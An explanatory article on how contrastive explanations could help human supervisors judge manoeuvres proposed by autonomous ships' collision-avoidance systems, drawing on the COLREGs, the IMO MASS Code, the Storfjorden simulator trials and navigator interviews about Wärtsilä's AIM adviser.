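# Contrastive explanations of autonomous collision-avoidance manoeuvres for human supervisors of ships

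## Supervising an autonomous ship, and what a contrastive explanation is

An autonomous ship's collision-avoidance system is software that detects a risk of collision with another vessel and proposes, or carries out, a manoeuvre to remove it. A qualified person, the supervisor, monitors the system from the bridge or from shore and can take control. When the system proposes a manoeuvre the supervisor did not expect, a contrastive explanation tells them why it chose that manoeuvre rather than the one they had in mind, and includes only the differences between the two. Researchers have tried such explanations with self-driving cars and mobile robots. The only direct evidence at sea comes from *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), an exploratory study in which Jose, Madsen and colleagues built contrastive explanations for a ship's collision-avoidance system and showed them to four experienced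 officers. Other evidence on explanations and supervisors comes from other displays, other kinds of explanation or other vehicles.

Suppose a cargo ship is heading due north at 12 knots in open water and clear weather. A second ship is four nautical miles (about 7.4 km) ahead, slightly to the right of the bow, heading south at the same speed. The supervisor has watched it for some minutes and concluded that the two will pass right side to right side, so the cargo ship should hold its course. Then the collision-avoidance system raises an alert and proposes a 30-degree turn to starboard (right), starting in one minute. This looks wrong to the supervisor because the turn would take the ship across the other's path, when it could have stayed clear. The turn may still be correct, and the supervisor has until it starts to find out.

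### Accept or take over

Jose and colleagues give the supervisor two choices in this position: approve the manoeuvre, or take control of the ship. The supervisor cannot send a proposal back and ask for another. A supervisor who approves without understanding makes the ship no safer than if nobody had been watching. One who takes control when the proposed manoeuvre was sound has to devise another with less time left. A designer could also let the system carry out the manoeuvre unless the supervisor stops it. The supervisor would face the same question, but silence would count as consent.

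This job is unlikely to disappear soon. Kei (2026) writes in *MASS Momentum* that the industry's focus is shifting from fully unmanned ships to a range of supervised and remotely supported operations. Kei is a vice president of ABS, a classification society that certifies ships, and so has a commercial interest in how the market develops. But Jose and colleagues, who are university researchers, also expect autonomous ships to need trained supervisors for the near future, above all when there is a risk of collision or grounding.

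A supervisor on board has the bridge windows, the radar and the helm, while one ashore in a remote operations centre works from screens that show what the ship's cameras and other sensors pick up. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, distinguish remote control, in which the operator steers the ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator watches and steps in only when the situation calls for it. They divide supervising operators into "backup" operators, who keep evaluating the navigational information and decide whether to take over, and "passive-control" operators, who stand by until the system requests help.

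That last difference matters a good deal for explanations. When the alert comes, the backup operator already has a picture of the traffic and an expectation about what the ship should do. The operator on standby may have neither. An operator with no expectation has no particular alternative to ask about, and first needs to learn what is around the ship.

### Instruments, rules and seamanship

Radar gives the distance and direction of other vessels and, after some tracking, their course and speed. The electronic chart shows the ship's own position, the planned route and the surrounding depths and coast, and can overlay other traffic. Navigators constantly use two numbers that the equipment calculates from the tracks. The closest point of approach, or CPA, is the smallest distance that will separate the ship and another vessel if both hold course and speed. The time to the closest point of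 approach, or TCPA, is the time left until they are that close.

The calculation is short. Let **r** be the position of the other ship relative to one's own, and **v** its velocity relative to one's own. Then

TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

CPA = |**r** + **v** × TCPA|

Suppose the other ship in the encounter above is 4 nautical miles ahead and 0.2 miles to the right. Each ship is travelling at 12 knots, so the distance ahead shrinks at 24 knots and reaches zero in 10 minutes, which is the TCPA. The sideways gap stays the same, so the CPA is 0.2 miles, or about 370 metres. If the autonomous ship turns 30 degrees to starboard one minute from now, the CPA rises to about 0.7 miles and the other ship passes on the left. This figure ignores the time the ship takes to turn. Both results assume that the other ship keeps its course and speed.

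The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, the COLREGs, set out vessels' duties in three main kinds of encounter between vessels in sight of one another, which the online *COLREG Rules* summarises. A vessel that overtakes another must keep out of its way. Two power-driven vessels that meet head-on must each turn to starboard, so that they pass left side to left side. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side must keep clear. The vessel that must keep clear, called the give-way vessel, must act early and substantially. The other, the stand-on vessel, should hold its course and speed. If the give-way vessel fails to keep clear, the stand-on vessel may act to avoid a collision "by her manoeuvre alone", according to the outline of Rule 17 in IMO's *COLREG*. A head-on meeting has no stand-on vessel, since both ships must turn.

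The supervisor and the system in the example classify the encounter differently. If a gap of 0.2 miles counts as passing clear, there is no risk of collision and holding course is proper. Otherwise, this is a head-on meeting and both ships must turn to starboard. The COLREGs, reprinted in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, support the system's classification. Under Rule 7, navigators must assume a risk of collision whenever there is doubt or the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change. In the minute the supervisor has to decide, the other ship's bearing shifts by about a third of a degree.

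But the rules do not specify how far apart ships must pass or how early they must act. Rule 8 requires action "in ample time" and with "due regard to the observance of good seamanship", an alteration large enough for the other vessel to notice readily, and a passing "at a safe distance". Under Rule 2, complying with the rules does not excuse anyone from taking precautions that "the ordinary practice of seamen" or special circumstances may require, and a vessel may depart from the rules when immediate danger makes it necessary. Navigators use their training and experience to judge what distances and times are adequate.

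The programmer of a collision-avoidance system has to turn qualitative rules into numbers and decide, say, that half a mile is safe and a quarter is not. *Autonomous ships and the COLREGS*, a 2019 conference paper, discusses the problems programmers face in coding such rules and argues for predictable behaviour and transparent automation in response. A competent supervisor may have settled on a different figure, so the system's proposal can look strange even to someone who knows the rules well. An explanation that only cited the COLREGs would not help, because the system and the supervisor are both already following them.

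### What the international code requires

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets out what the supervisor must be able to do in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The code applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory instrument, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Until then, governments can try the code out.

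Under the code, every autonomous ship has a human master who is responsible for it at all times. The master may be ashore only if nobody is on board. Crew and remote operators who manage the ship's operations should be able to understand and interpret the system's output, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness and assume control. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, independent of that system, and immediate in effect. Operators in shore centres should also know the state of the connection to the ship and where it is currently being controlled from. One centre may operate several ships, and its displays should then be able to sort alerts by ship.

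The code is broad and rather vague about explanations. Software should be "transparent and explainable" throughout its working life and in every decision it takes part in. This means an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its methods of operation, along with data sources and documentation that an auditor can check. A supervisor would learn much of this in training, long before any encounter. The IMO text does not require a system to give its reason for a particular turn or to compare the turn with an alternative. The clause on controllability comes closer, because it calls for operators to receive accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information. Designers and national authorities have to work out whether "sufficient" information includes a reason, and what sort of reason.

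### Fact and foil

In a 1990 work on contrastive explanation, the philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the *fact* and the alternative people compare it with the *foil*. The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this idea to a wide audience in artificial intelligence with a 2019 survey of social science research on explanation. People who ask why something happened usually have a foil in mind, even if they don't state it, and they expect to hear selected causes rather than all of them. Jose and colleagues start from the same finding. For them, the fact is the manoeuvre the system proposes, and the foil is an alternative the supervisor specifies.

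For the ship heading north, the fact is the 30-degree turn to starboard, and the foil is holding course, which the supervisor expected the ship to do. The answer is that the ships would pass 0.2 miles apart on the present course but will pass about 0.7 miles apart after the turn.

The supervisor might instead ask why the ship should not turn to port, away from the other vessel. A 30-degree turn to port would give a CPA of about 1.1 miles if the other ship held its course, so on distance alone this foil is better than the fact. But the head-on rule requires the other ship to turn to its own starboard, which is west, and a turn to port would take the supervisor's ship west as well. The port turn should be rejected because it would achieve that CPA only if the other navigator ignored the rule.

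A third supervisor might have preferred to slow down, but speed has no effect on how close the ships come, because their courses are opposite and parallel. Dropping to 6 knots would delay the passing by about three minutes and leave the CPA at 0.2 miles. Another supervisor might agree with the turn but think it excessive. Turning only 10 degrees to starboard would be worse than doing nothing, because it would take the ship only just past the other's line and reduce the CPA to about 0.1 miles.

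The situation and the proposed manoeuvre are the same in all four cases, but the useful answer differs. A supervisor who wanted to slow down learns nothing about that option from reading that holding course leaves too small a gap. The main practical difficulty with contrastive explanations is that the system has to be told the supervisor's foil, or infer it, within the same minute.

### What the answer leaves out

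A full causal account of the starboard turn would include every sensor reading, the predicted track of the other ship, the manoeuvres considered by the planner (the part of the system that compares candidates), and the weight the planner gave to safety, the rules, and staying close to the nominal route. The nominal route is the course and speed the ship would keep if there were nothing to avoid. Most of the account would be the same for the fact and the foil, so a contrastive explanation can leave it out. Jose and colleagues argue for contrastive explanations on the ground that such explanations direct attention to a key factor instead of all the causes. Their method, which derives the explanation from the planner's scores for the two manoeuvres, goes further and keeps only the points on which the fact does better.

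An explanation this brief can omit drawbacks that a supervisor might want to know about. The starboard turn also lengthens the route and takes the ship across the other's bow, at a distance of nearly three miles, but an explanation restricted to the advantages of the chosen manoeuvre will not include this. Errors common to both options are a worse problem. If the system has misjudged the other ship's course, it has calculated both passing distances from the same wrong track, and the comparison between them will look just as clear. A contrastive explanation gives the reason for choosing one manoeuvre over another, given the system's assessment of the situation, but it does not show whether that assessment is correct.

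Counterfactual explanations describe what would have to differ for the system to act otherwise, whereas contrastive explanations compare two manoeuvres in the same situation. Suppose the planner in the example requires a passing distance of half a mile. A counterfactual explanation could then be that the ship would have held its course if the other ship's track had lain half a mile or more to the right, instead of 0.2 miles. The terms overlap somewhat, since "if we held course, we would pass at 0.2 miles" is part of a contrastive explanation but is also counterfactual in the ordinary sense. Knowing the half-mile threshold would help a supervisor anticipate what the system will do in later encounters, or notice that the current encounter has changed. But when the supervisor has a minute left to accept or refuse a manoeuvre, a comparison with their own plan seems more relevant to the decision.

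### Transparency, explainability and situation awareness

Jose and colleagues adopt the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's distinction between two ways of keeping a supervisor informed. Transparency means sharing what the system perceives and what it is doing. Explainability means clarifying the objectives and decision-making behind those actions. A display that shows the other ship's predicted track, the proposed turn and when it will begin is transparent. It becomes explanatory when it adds that the turn is meant to widen a gap of 0.2 miles. Zhang and colleagues, however, treat "automation transparency" as another name for explainable artificial intelligence. The distinction matters because an experiment showing that one of the two helps navigators does not by itself show that the other would.

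Both are supposed to serve situation awareness, which Zhang and colleagues define in the standard way as perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting how it will soon develop. The IMO code's definition has the same three parts, which researchers number as levels, and adds the condition of the ship's own systems. In the encounter, level 1 is seeing a ship four miles ahead, a little to the right, on a southerly course at 12 knots. Level 2 is recognising a head-on meeting with a risk of collision. Level 3 is foreseeing that the ships will pass 370 metres apart in ten minutes.

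The supervisor in the example had good awareness at level 1 and probably at level 3, but did not understand what 370 metres meant, which is a level 2 problem. A supervisor also needs awareness of the system at all three levels: what it has detected, what its actions are meant to achieve, and what it will do next. Transparency can supply the first and last, but a supervisor who has both may still not know the purpose of the turn. In simulator trials set in Storfjorden, Norway, people in that position misjudged proposals.

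## The Storfjorden trials: judging a manoeuvre without being told the reason

Norwegian researchers used a ship-bridge simulator to test how well seven navigators could supervise a collision-avoidance system that gave no reasons for its proposals. Each navigator saw where the system intended to take the ship and had one to two minutes to let it proceed or take over. They judged simple encounters well but did worse with complicated ones. In one complicated encounter, two of them overrode a sound manoeuvre and brought the ship too close to another vessel without realising it.

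### Eight encounters on a ferry route

The trials recreated traffic in Storfjorden, a fjord in north-western Norway that is three to four nautical miles wide in the trial area. Coastal ferries run north and south there every half hour, and the navigators' ship had to cross their route. The researchers picked eight difficult encounters from a record of 1,010 real ferry crossings. In several of these, the real ships had departed from the COLREGs. The navigators' simulated ship was an 80-metre container feeder, a small vessel that carries containers between ports, and it was easy to manoeuvre.

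In scenario 1, a ferry approaches from the right and the container ship must give way to it. Another vessel approaches from the left and should give way to the container ship, and a third poses no risk. The system proposes to pass behind the ferry. This complies with the rules, so the supervisor should not intervene. In some other scenarios, the system detects a possible conflict but proposes to hold course and speed, for example because the ship is the stand-on vessel.

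All seven navigators went through all eight scenarios in random order, which made 56 runs. Each navigator stayed away from the bridge until the system raised an alert, then walked in and learned when the manoeuvre would start. An extra electronic chart showed the original route as a solid line and the proposed deviation as a dotted red line. If the navigator did nothing, the autopilot followed the dotted line. The researchers chose a warning of one to two minutes as a compromise. An earlier alert would give the supervisor more time, but traffic predictions get less accurate further ahead, so the system would raise more false alarms and miss more real conflicts. The fastest navigator took over after only 15 seconds.

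*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) very probably describes the same experiment. It also reports seven participants and eight scenarios in a fjord in western Norway, with the same kind of display and the same source of traffic data. Neither publication says that the participants were the same people, but it is safer to count seven navigators than fourteen. Madsen and colleagues describe their participants as senior-year deck-officer students with at least two years at sea. The students were told that they were in a remote operations centre, in charge of eight ships, and could not follow any of them in detail. They therefore came to each encounter as standby supervisors, with no expectation of what the ship ought to do.

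The researchers scripted every manoeuvre shown by the dotted line, without using a planner, and made some of them poor on purpose. The participants in the 2023 account did not know this. Because of the script, all seven navigators judged the same proposal in the same traffic, which would be hard to arrange with a live system. But without a planner, there was no calculation from which the researchers could have derived an explanation.

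### Scoring a supervisor

To score the navigators, the researchers needed to know when taking over was right, so they had three experts assess the scenarios independently. Their method calls for giving the experts all the relevant information, including replays, and dropping any scenario on which they disagree. This gives a clear standard for scoring, but it also removes encounters that supervisors will meet at sea, in which competent navigators differ over whether a change of course is necessary or merely preferable.

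Each run then has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a run in which the navigator took over in time and needed to. In a false negative (FN), the navigator needed to take over but did not do so in time. A true negative (TN) is a sound manoeuvre that the navigator left alone, and a false positive (FP) is a sound manoeuvre that the navigator interrupted. Three measures follow:

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

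specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Sensitivity is the share of bad proposals the supervisor stops, specificity is the share of sound proposals the supervisor lets through, and accuracy is the share of all proposals the supervisor judges correctly.

Over the 56 runs, true positives happened to equal true negatives, and the navigators as a group interrupted sound manoeuvres (false positives) as often as they failed to stop poor ones (false negatives). All three measures therefore had the same value for the group as a whole. These equal counts also mean that half of the runs, or four of the eight scenarios, called for a takeover.

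Individual navigators behaved very differently. Navigator 1 took over in seven of the eight scenarios, and navigator 4 in only two. Navigator 1 stopped all four poor manoeuvres, so the other three takeovers were needless. One of navigator 4's takeovers was in scenario 8, where it was right, but the other could have been either right or needless. The table shows the resulting scores, along with those of two imaginary supervisors who pay no attention to the traffic.

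| Supervisor | Takeovers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator 1 | 7 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Navigator 4, if both takeovers were right | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Navigator 4, if only one was right | 2 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Always takes over | 8 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0/4 = 0.00 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Never takes over | 0 | 0/4 = 0.00 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/8 = 0.50 |

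Navigator 1 had perfect sensitivity but judged only one more scenario correctly than someone who took over every time would have. Navigator 4 let at least two of the four poor manoeuvres go ahead. The consequences might have been mild, since Madsen and colleagues write that none of the poor proposals in their experiment would have caused a collision. Navigator 7, the best of the seven, scored high on both sensitivity and specificity, so the task was possible with the information on the chart.

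A system that is wrong half the time would not be used at sea, and the scores look different with a better one. Suppose that 5 proposals in 100 are bad. A supervisor with navigator 1's rates would stop all five but would also interrupt about 71 of the 95 sound manoeuvres. A supervisor who never took over would be right 95 times in 100 but would stop none of the bad proposals. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of supervision, and a trial of explanations ought to report sensitivity and specificity separately. If an explanation only made supervisors more willing to accept proposals, it would raise specificity and lower sensitivity, and with a good system overall accuracy would rise even though supervisors missed more of the bad proposals.

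### Taking over when there was no need

The researchers suggest that sensitivity may matter more than specificity, because the supervisor's job is to stop dangerous manoeuvres. On that view, a needless takeover is mostly wasted effort, which is serious only for someone watching several ships. Scenario 5 gives a reason to doubt this.

In scenario 8, all seven navigators took over, and all were right to. In scenario 5, the experts saw no need for a takeover, but five of the seven navigators took over, which gives an accuracy of 2/7, or 0.29. Two of the five then got into a close-quarters situation, where the ships are so near each other that there is little room for another mistake. Interviews afterwards showed that these navigators did not realise this had happened and thought they had acted properly and understood the traffic.

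In scenario 5, a ferry gave way to a larger cruise ship in a crossing, although it was the stand-on vessel and should have held its course. *Safe and efficient maneuvering of a Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship* (2022) reports that mariners sometimes deviate from the steering rules out of good seamanship, either to make their own operations more efficient or out of courtesy. A supervisor or planner relying on the COLREGs to predict the ferry's track would have put the ferry in the wrong place, and a contrastive explanation would not have exposed the planner's error.

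Several of the navigators who took over unnecessarily said they wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as quickly as possible. They may well have agreed with the system and objected only to waiting, but the scoring counts their takeovers as false positives. They needed a way to approve the manoeuvre and have it start at once, which the researchers recommend. Giving them a reason for the turn would not have stopped them from taking over.

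Treating needless takeovers purely as errors is also risky. In Ocean Autonomy's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology ask whether penalising operators for taking control could influence critical safety decisions. If an employer counted needless takeovers against its supervisors, some would presumably wait longer before stepping in, even when they should step in. The trials do not show how many needless takeovers are worth accepting to prevent one bad manoeuvre, which depends on how often the system is wrong and how dangerous each kind of error is in the waters concerned.

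### When the route gives away its reason

The researchers explain the difference between simple and complex encounters by what a navigator can infer from the dotted line. If one ship is crossing from the right and the system proposes a turn to starboard, the navigator can conclude that the system has detected the other ship, has recognised that it must give way, and is turning to do so. The navigator would draw the same first two conclusions if the system proposed a change of speed to keep clear instead. The navigator doesn't need to be told the reason because only one fits. Comments from two officers in the study by Jose and colleagues are consistent with this. One found the trajectory enough in a simple encounter, and another thought explanations useful when several ships were involved.

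With more ships, the same line can fit more than one plan. Madsen and colleagues describe an encounter in which two vessels approach from the right. Participants thought the proposed route turned to port and passed ahead of both, but it passed behind the first vessel and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. The proposal was one of the poor ones, so the participants were right to be wary of it, although they had misread the manoeuvre. Five of the seven said in interviews that suggestions were much harder to understand when the system had to take more than one ship into account.

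A short contrastive explanation might have corrected this misunderstanding. A supervisor who asked why the ship should not pass ahead of both vessels would have learned that it was not going to pass ahead of the first. But the correction would have come from the explanation's description of the route, so a display that marked which side of each vessel the ship would pass could have corrected the misunderstanding without giving reasons.

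The trials only partly support the researchers' account. As they say, supervisors have more trouble understanding the system's plan in complex traffic, but they also have more trouble understanding the traffic itself. The eight scenarios came from real crossings and differed in many respects at once, so the lower scores in complex traffic could reflect either difficulty or both. Giving reasons for the manoeuvre would help most with understanding the plan. Every navigator worked without explanations, so the results cannot show how much explanations would have improved anyone's judgement.

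### Thinking that one understands

After the runs, the researchers asked each navigator how well they had understood the reasoning behind the system's suggestions. They found no clear connection between these ratings and how accurately the navigators judged the suggestions, although one would be expected if navigators go wrong because they cannot see the system's reasons. Navigators who felt they understood less also did not take over more often.

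This counts against the case for explanations, but less than it first seems to. With only seven participants, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The ratings also measure differences between people, whereas the researchers' account concerns differences between encounters. A navigator may understand what the system is doing in scenario 1 but not in scenario 5, and a single rating at the end averages the two. Asking for a rating after every run would have been a better test.

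The result casts more doubt on self-reports. The two navigators who came too close to another ship in scenario 5 were confident they had understood the situation. In the 2023 account, participants rated their understanding of the system's reasoning from 0 to 100. Their ratings ranged from 21 to 78, with a mean of 59. They also rated the accuracy of its suggestions, with a mean of 60. Participants who thought they understood the system better also tended to rate it as more accurate (a correlation of about 0.89), although half of its suggestions were poor. Two of the seven said that no suggestion had been misleading.

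This pattern may arise because people who understand a suggestion are inclined to think it correct, or because people who agree with a suggestion assume they know the reason for it. Either way, when navigators say an explanation helped them understand, that is weak evidence that they will now catch a bad manoeuvre. To test whether they will, an experimenter has to include bad manoeuvres and count how many the navigators stop.

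### What the participants asked to see

Madsen and colleagues also asked their participants to draw and describe a better display. On average, the participants rated the importance of understanding the system's reasoning at 87 out of 100. They rated their understanding of how the system built up its picture of the surroundings at only 40, and all seven wanted information about this. Three wanted the system to mark the ships it had taken into account. With these marks, a supervisor could notice that the system had overlooked a ship.

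Four participants wanted to know which COLREG rules the system was applying and why it had selected its manoeuvre as the correct one. Two wanted to see several possible manoeuvres in order of priority. All seven asked for a trial function that would let them run the encounter forward and see how the manoeuvre would turn out. Navigators already know the idea from radar equipment, which can simulate the effect of a planned course change.

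Another proposal was an animation in two windows, available on demand. One window would show the system's prediction of the encounter if the ship carried out the manoeuvre, and the other its prediction if the ship did nothing. This is a contrastive explanation in pictures, with the proposed manoeuvre as the fact and the nominal route as the foil. The supervisor would still have to spot the difference that matters, which is easy with one other ship but harder with four.

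The participants were new to the system and saw it handle only eight encounters, all difficult, so practice might change both their scores and what they wanted from the system. The researchers recommended running each scenario twice, once with a plain chart and once with a chart that marked the ships the system had considered, and comparing the accuracy. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues later tested displays with several layers of added information in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (2025). Navigators who have used a commercial decision-support system have also described what they would want to know about its suggestions.

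## The Wärtsilä adviser: what navigators wanted to know about its suggestions

Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, interviewed 19 Swedish navigators and students who had tried Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM) in a simulator. AIM, made by the Finnish marine technology company Wärtsilä, suggests manoeuvres while the navigator steers the ship. The participants judged its suggestions mainly by comparing them with their own plans, and they wanted to know how and why AIM had generated them.

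This was decision support rather than supervision. The navigators had the helm throughout, could ignore AIM, and had followed the traffic from the start of each run. They also had far more time than the one or two minutes allowed in Storfjorden.

### How AIM makes a suggestion

AIM combines the tracks of nearby ships with the chart, the ship's planned route and its ability to turn and stop. The user sets a minimum CPA, a TCPA that fixes how far ahead AIM looks for conflicts, and the shortest delay before a manoeuvre may start. In the trials these were half a nautical mile, 24 minutes and two minutes. If another ship was going to pass within half a mile in the next 24 minutes, AIM marked it in red and suggested a change of course or speed. It assumed that all other ships would hold their course and speed.

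The settings strongly affect the suggestion. Suppose two ships meet exactly head-on at 12 knots each, and only one of them turns. If it turns 24 minutes before they would meet, about 6 degrees is enough to open a gap of half a mile. If it waits until 6 minutes before, it needs about 24 degrees. A longer TCPA setting therefore tends to produce earlier, gentler turns. Neither a long nor a short setting is simply better, because Rule 8 of the COLREGs asks for both early action and a noticeable alteration.

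AIM draws its main suggestion on an electronic chart, with a dashed red line to the ship the manoeuvre mainly concerns. The user can click to view alternatives, or "play ahead" any suggestion to see where the ships would end up. Once the user accepts a change of course, it becomes part of the route, which a suitable autopilot will follow.

Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, give a fuller account of the same trials. They write that Wärtsilä, for commercial reasons, did not disclose the algorithm in detail and told them only that AIM draws on the COLREGs, grounding avoidance, and statistics on how ships normally behave. The researchers therefore could not have told a participant why AIM suggested one manoeuvre rather than another.

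### What became of the product

AIM was not on sale for ships at the time of the trials, although Wärtsilä had delivered a version to a traffic centre in Varna, Bulgaria, in December 2019. That version advises operators on shore and bases its predictions on how ships typically move in the area. In Wärtsilä's *The evolving intelligence behind smart navigation*, an undated article written after the trials, a company manager expected AIM to go on sale as a decision-support tool within the year.

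Wärtsilä left Russia in 2022, closed its digital technologies office in St Petersburg and wrote off about €75 million on Voyage, the division responsible for AIM, according to the company's *Exit from the Russian market*. It merged Voyage into another division at the start of 2023 (DredgeWire, 2023). Its current brochure for electronic charts lists a trial-manoeuvre function, which simulates a turn or stop before the navigator makes it, but not AIM (Wärtsilä, 2026). This suggests that the company does not sell AIM to ships today, though it may offer the system in some other form.

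Other companies are still developing such advisers. Anschütz has one that calculates safe manoeuvring options, according to Ferry Shipping News' *Smart collision avoidance for ferries and passenger vessels*.

### Three ships, three bridges

The researchers ran the trials in late 2020 at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, which has a simulator with several full ship's bridges. Seven of the 19 participants were fourth-year students, four taught at Chalmers, three were serving officers and two were pilots. All were Swedish men. Fifteen already had a positive or very positive view of decision support, and none had a negative one.

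Each scenario involved three ships in good visibility and calm weather, and lasted about 25 minutes. Up to three participants took part at once, each commanding one ship. The other ships in an encounter therefore had navigators who were also trying to avoid a collision, whereas in many simulator studies they follow a script. Every participant sailed three different scenarios, some with AIM and some without.

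Before each run, the participants had ten minutes to study the traffic. They wrote down which ship they would act for, what they would do and when, and what they expected the others to do. After the last run, the researchers interviewed them together for about an hour, and two researchers independently sorted the answers into themes. These themes show what came up in the discussions, but not how many of the 19 held each view. Participants may also have influenced one another.

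### Agreement as a test of the system

Navigators found it reassuring when AIM suggested what they already meant to do. Participants called AIM a "confirmation tool" and a "thought checker", and one said it felt like having a co-pilot.

Participants who saw an odd suggestion early in a scenario criticised it strongly and soon dismissed AIM as useless or even dangerous. Those who had first seen suggestions they agreed with were more tolerant of odd ones later. A few participants welcomed suggestions that challenged their plan, as long as these followed the rules and kept the ship out of danger.

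This is a natural but not very reliable way to judge an unfamiliar adviser. AIM's suggestion can match the navigator's plan when both are wrong, and an early disagreement may be the only time AIM detects something the navigator missed. A navigator who has stopped looking at the suggestions gains nothing from later ones. An explanation could be especially valuable at the first disagreement, when the navigator is deciding whether to keep looking at them. The researchers did not test this, because AIM gave no reasons in any run.

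Weber and colleagues compared the navigators' written plans with AIM's first suggestion and found that 40 of 55 plans (73%) matched it closely or moderately. Of those 40, 23 were only moderate matches, meaning that the navigator planned the same kind of manoeuvre but might make it later and more sharply. The remaining 15 plans had little or nothing in common with the suggestion.

The figure may be slightly too high. Weber and colleagues write that the instructor switched AIM on after the participants had written their plans, but elsewhere they list AIM among the aids available for planning. If some participants saw the suggestion first, it may have shaped their plans. Roughly half of the plans came from runs without AIM, which this could not have affected.

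In 11 of the 29 runs with AIM, the navigator followed a suggestion instead of the original plan, and Weber and colleagues judged that AIM had probably influenced the decision. But most participants made only small changes. Only seven of all the runs, with or without AIM, ended with a manoeuvre quite different from the plan, so at least four of the 11 must have been small adjustments. The counts do not show whether the changes were improvements.

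### A black box, and too many screens

Interview participants called AIM a "black box" several times and said that one would hesitate to trust it. They wanted to know how and why it generated its suggestions, and what it could and could not do. Aylward and colleagues argue that greater transparency would let navigators spend more effort deciding whether to use a suggestion and less working out why it had appeared.

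The participants also knew that more information could overload them. One of the less experienced participants opposed adding more systems or screens, because electronic charts already had more functions than most people knew about. Participants expected to use AIM less in busy traffic, where they would rather look out of the window and at the radar. This is a problem for designing explanations, because the crowded encounters that confused navigators in Storfjorden are also the ones that leave the least attention for reading.

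No participant is reported to have explicitly asked for a contrastive explanation. Those who wanted to know "how" and "why" could equally have wanted a description of the algorithm, a list of the rules applied, or better training. The argument for contrastive explanations depends on how the participants used the suggestions.

### The navigator's own plan as the foil

If navigators compare a suggestion with their own plan, they will want to know why it differs from what they were going to do, so the natural foil for an explanation is the navigator's plan. The explanation could be short, because it would only have to cover the difference. It could also stay off the screen when there was no difference, which would partly address the worry about overload. On the figures from Chalmers, about a quarter of the plans would have needed an explanation of a different manoeuvre, and many others an explanation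 of the timing.

One scenario, off the Swedish province of Halland, shows what such an explanation might have to cover. The navigator's ship, Alpha, was overtaking one ship, Charlie, about three miles away, and meeting another, Bravo, head-on at about 12 miles. Land limited the room to starboard. AIM suggested a turn to port, which looked wrong under the head-on rule and which only one participant had considered.

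Weber and colleagues suggest that the port turn could still be good seamanship, because it would keep Alpha away from both the land and Charlie, and Bravo was arguably too far off for the head-on rule to apply yet. A navigator who had planned to pass Charlie on the other side would need to hear about the land, whereas one worried about that rule would need to hear about Bravo's distance. But the researchers reconstructed these reasons themselves. They also note that AIM was advising Bravo to turn to starboard, towards the same side, so if both ships had followed its advice they might have ended up in a new crossing encounter.

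Differences in timing are harder to explain usefully. A navigator who planned the same turn for ten minutes later might ask why AIM suggested turning now. Much of the answer would be that the researchers had set the TCPA to 24 minutes, partly so that suggestions would appear as soon as a run began. Knowing this would give the navigator no more reason to turn early, but they would know which setting to change.

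Other misunderstandings could have been cleared up without a comparison. In one scenario, AIM proposed that a stand-on vessel hold course and speed for at least 15 minutes, then manoeuvre only as a last resort if the other ships failed to keep clear. Participants were puzzled that it suggested any manoeuvre. Some participants also mistook a full 360-degree turn, meant for emergencies, for an ordinary alternative. Labelling these manoeuvres "only if the others do not act" and "emergency" would have been enough.

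The navigator and AIM sometimes responded to different ships. They agreed on the main ship to avoid in 44 of 56 cases, but in only 13 of 21 on Alpha. In another scenario, some participants thought Alpha was overtaking Bravo, while AIM treated the two as crossing, which changes who must give way. Comparing two turns would not explain this disagreement, because the navigator would first have to learn that AIM had classified the encounter differently.

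The navigator's plan may not always be available as a foil. The participants had ten minutes to form a plan and had to write it down, which probably made them more likely to compare it with AIM's suggestion. A standby supervisor may have no plan. If the supervisor has one and the system has to infer it, AIM's second choice would be a poor guess, since it matched only 17 of the 55 plans. The third choice matched 5 of 43.

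An explanation that appeared only after a disagreement would also not help when the navigator and the system make the same mistake. A navigator who agreed with a bad suggestion would see no explanation to prompt a second look, which matters if people tend to over-rely on such systems.

### Playing a manoeuvre ahead

For safety, participants most valued being able to play a manoeuvre ahead, which shows what will happen but not why AIM suggested it. Some called this an "advanced trial manoeuvre", after the trial function on radar. They used it to see how an encounter might unfold and when they could return to their route. One participant wanted to "let the computer do the mathematical work" and then use seamanship to decide.

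This is a serious alternative to a contrastive explanation. A navigator can play AIM's main suggestion, then an alternative, and compare the results. If their own plan is not among the alternatives, they can try it with the radar's trial function. Nobody has to tell the system what the foil is, and the navigator sees each manoeuvre's drawbacks and advantages. In the encounter described at the beginning, playing both options would show how much wider the ships would pass after the starboard turn, and a written explanation would add little.

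Playing manoeuvres takes time. The navigators at Chalmers could play several and still act early, but a supervisor with one minute left might manage only one or two.

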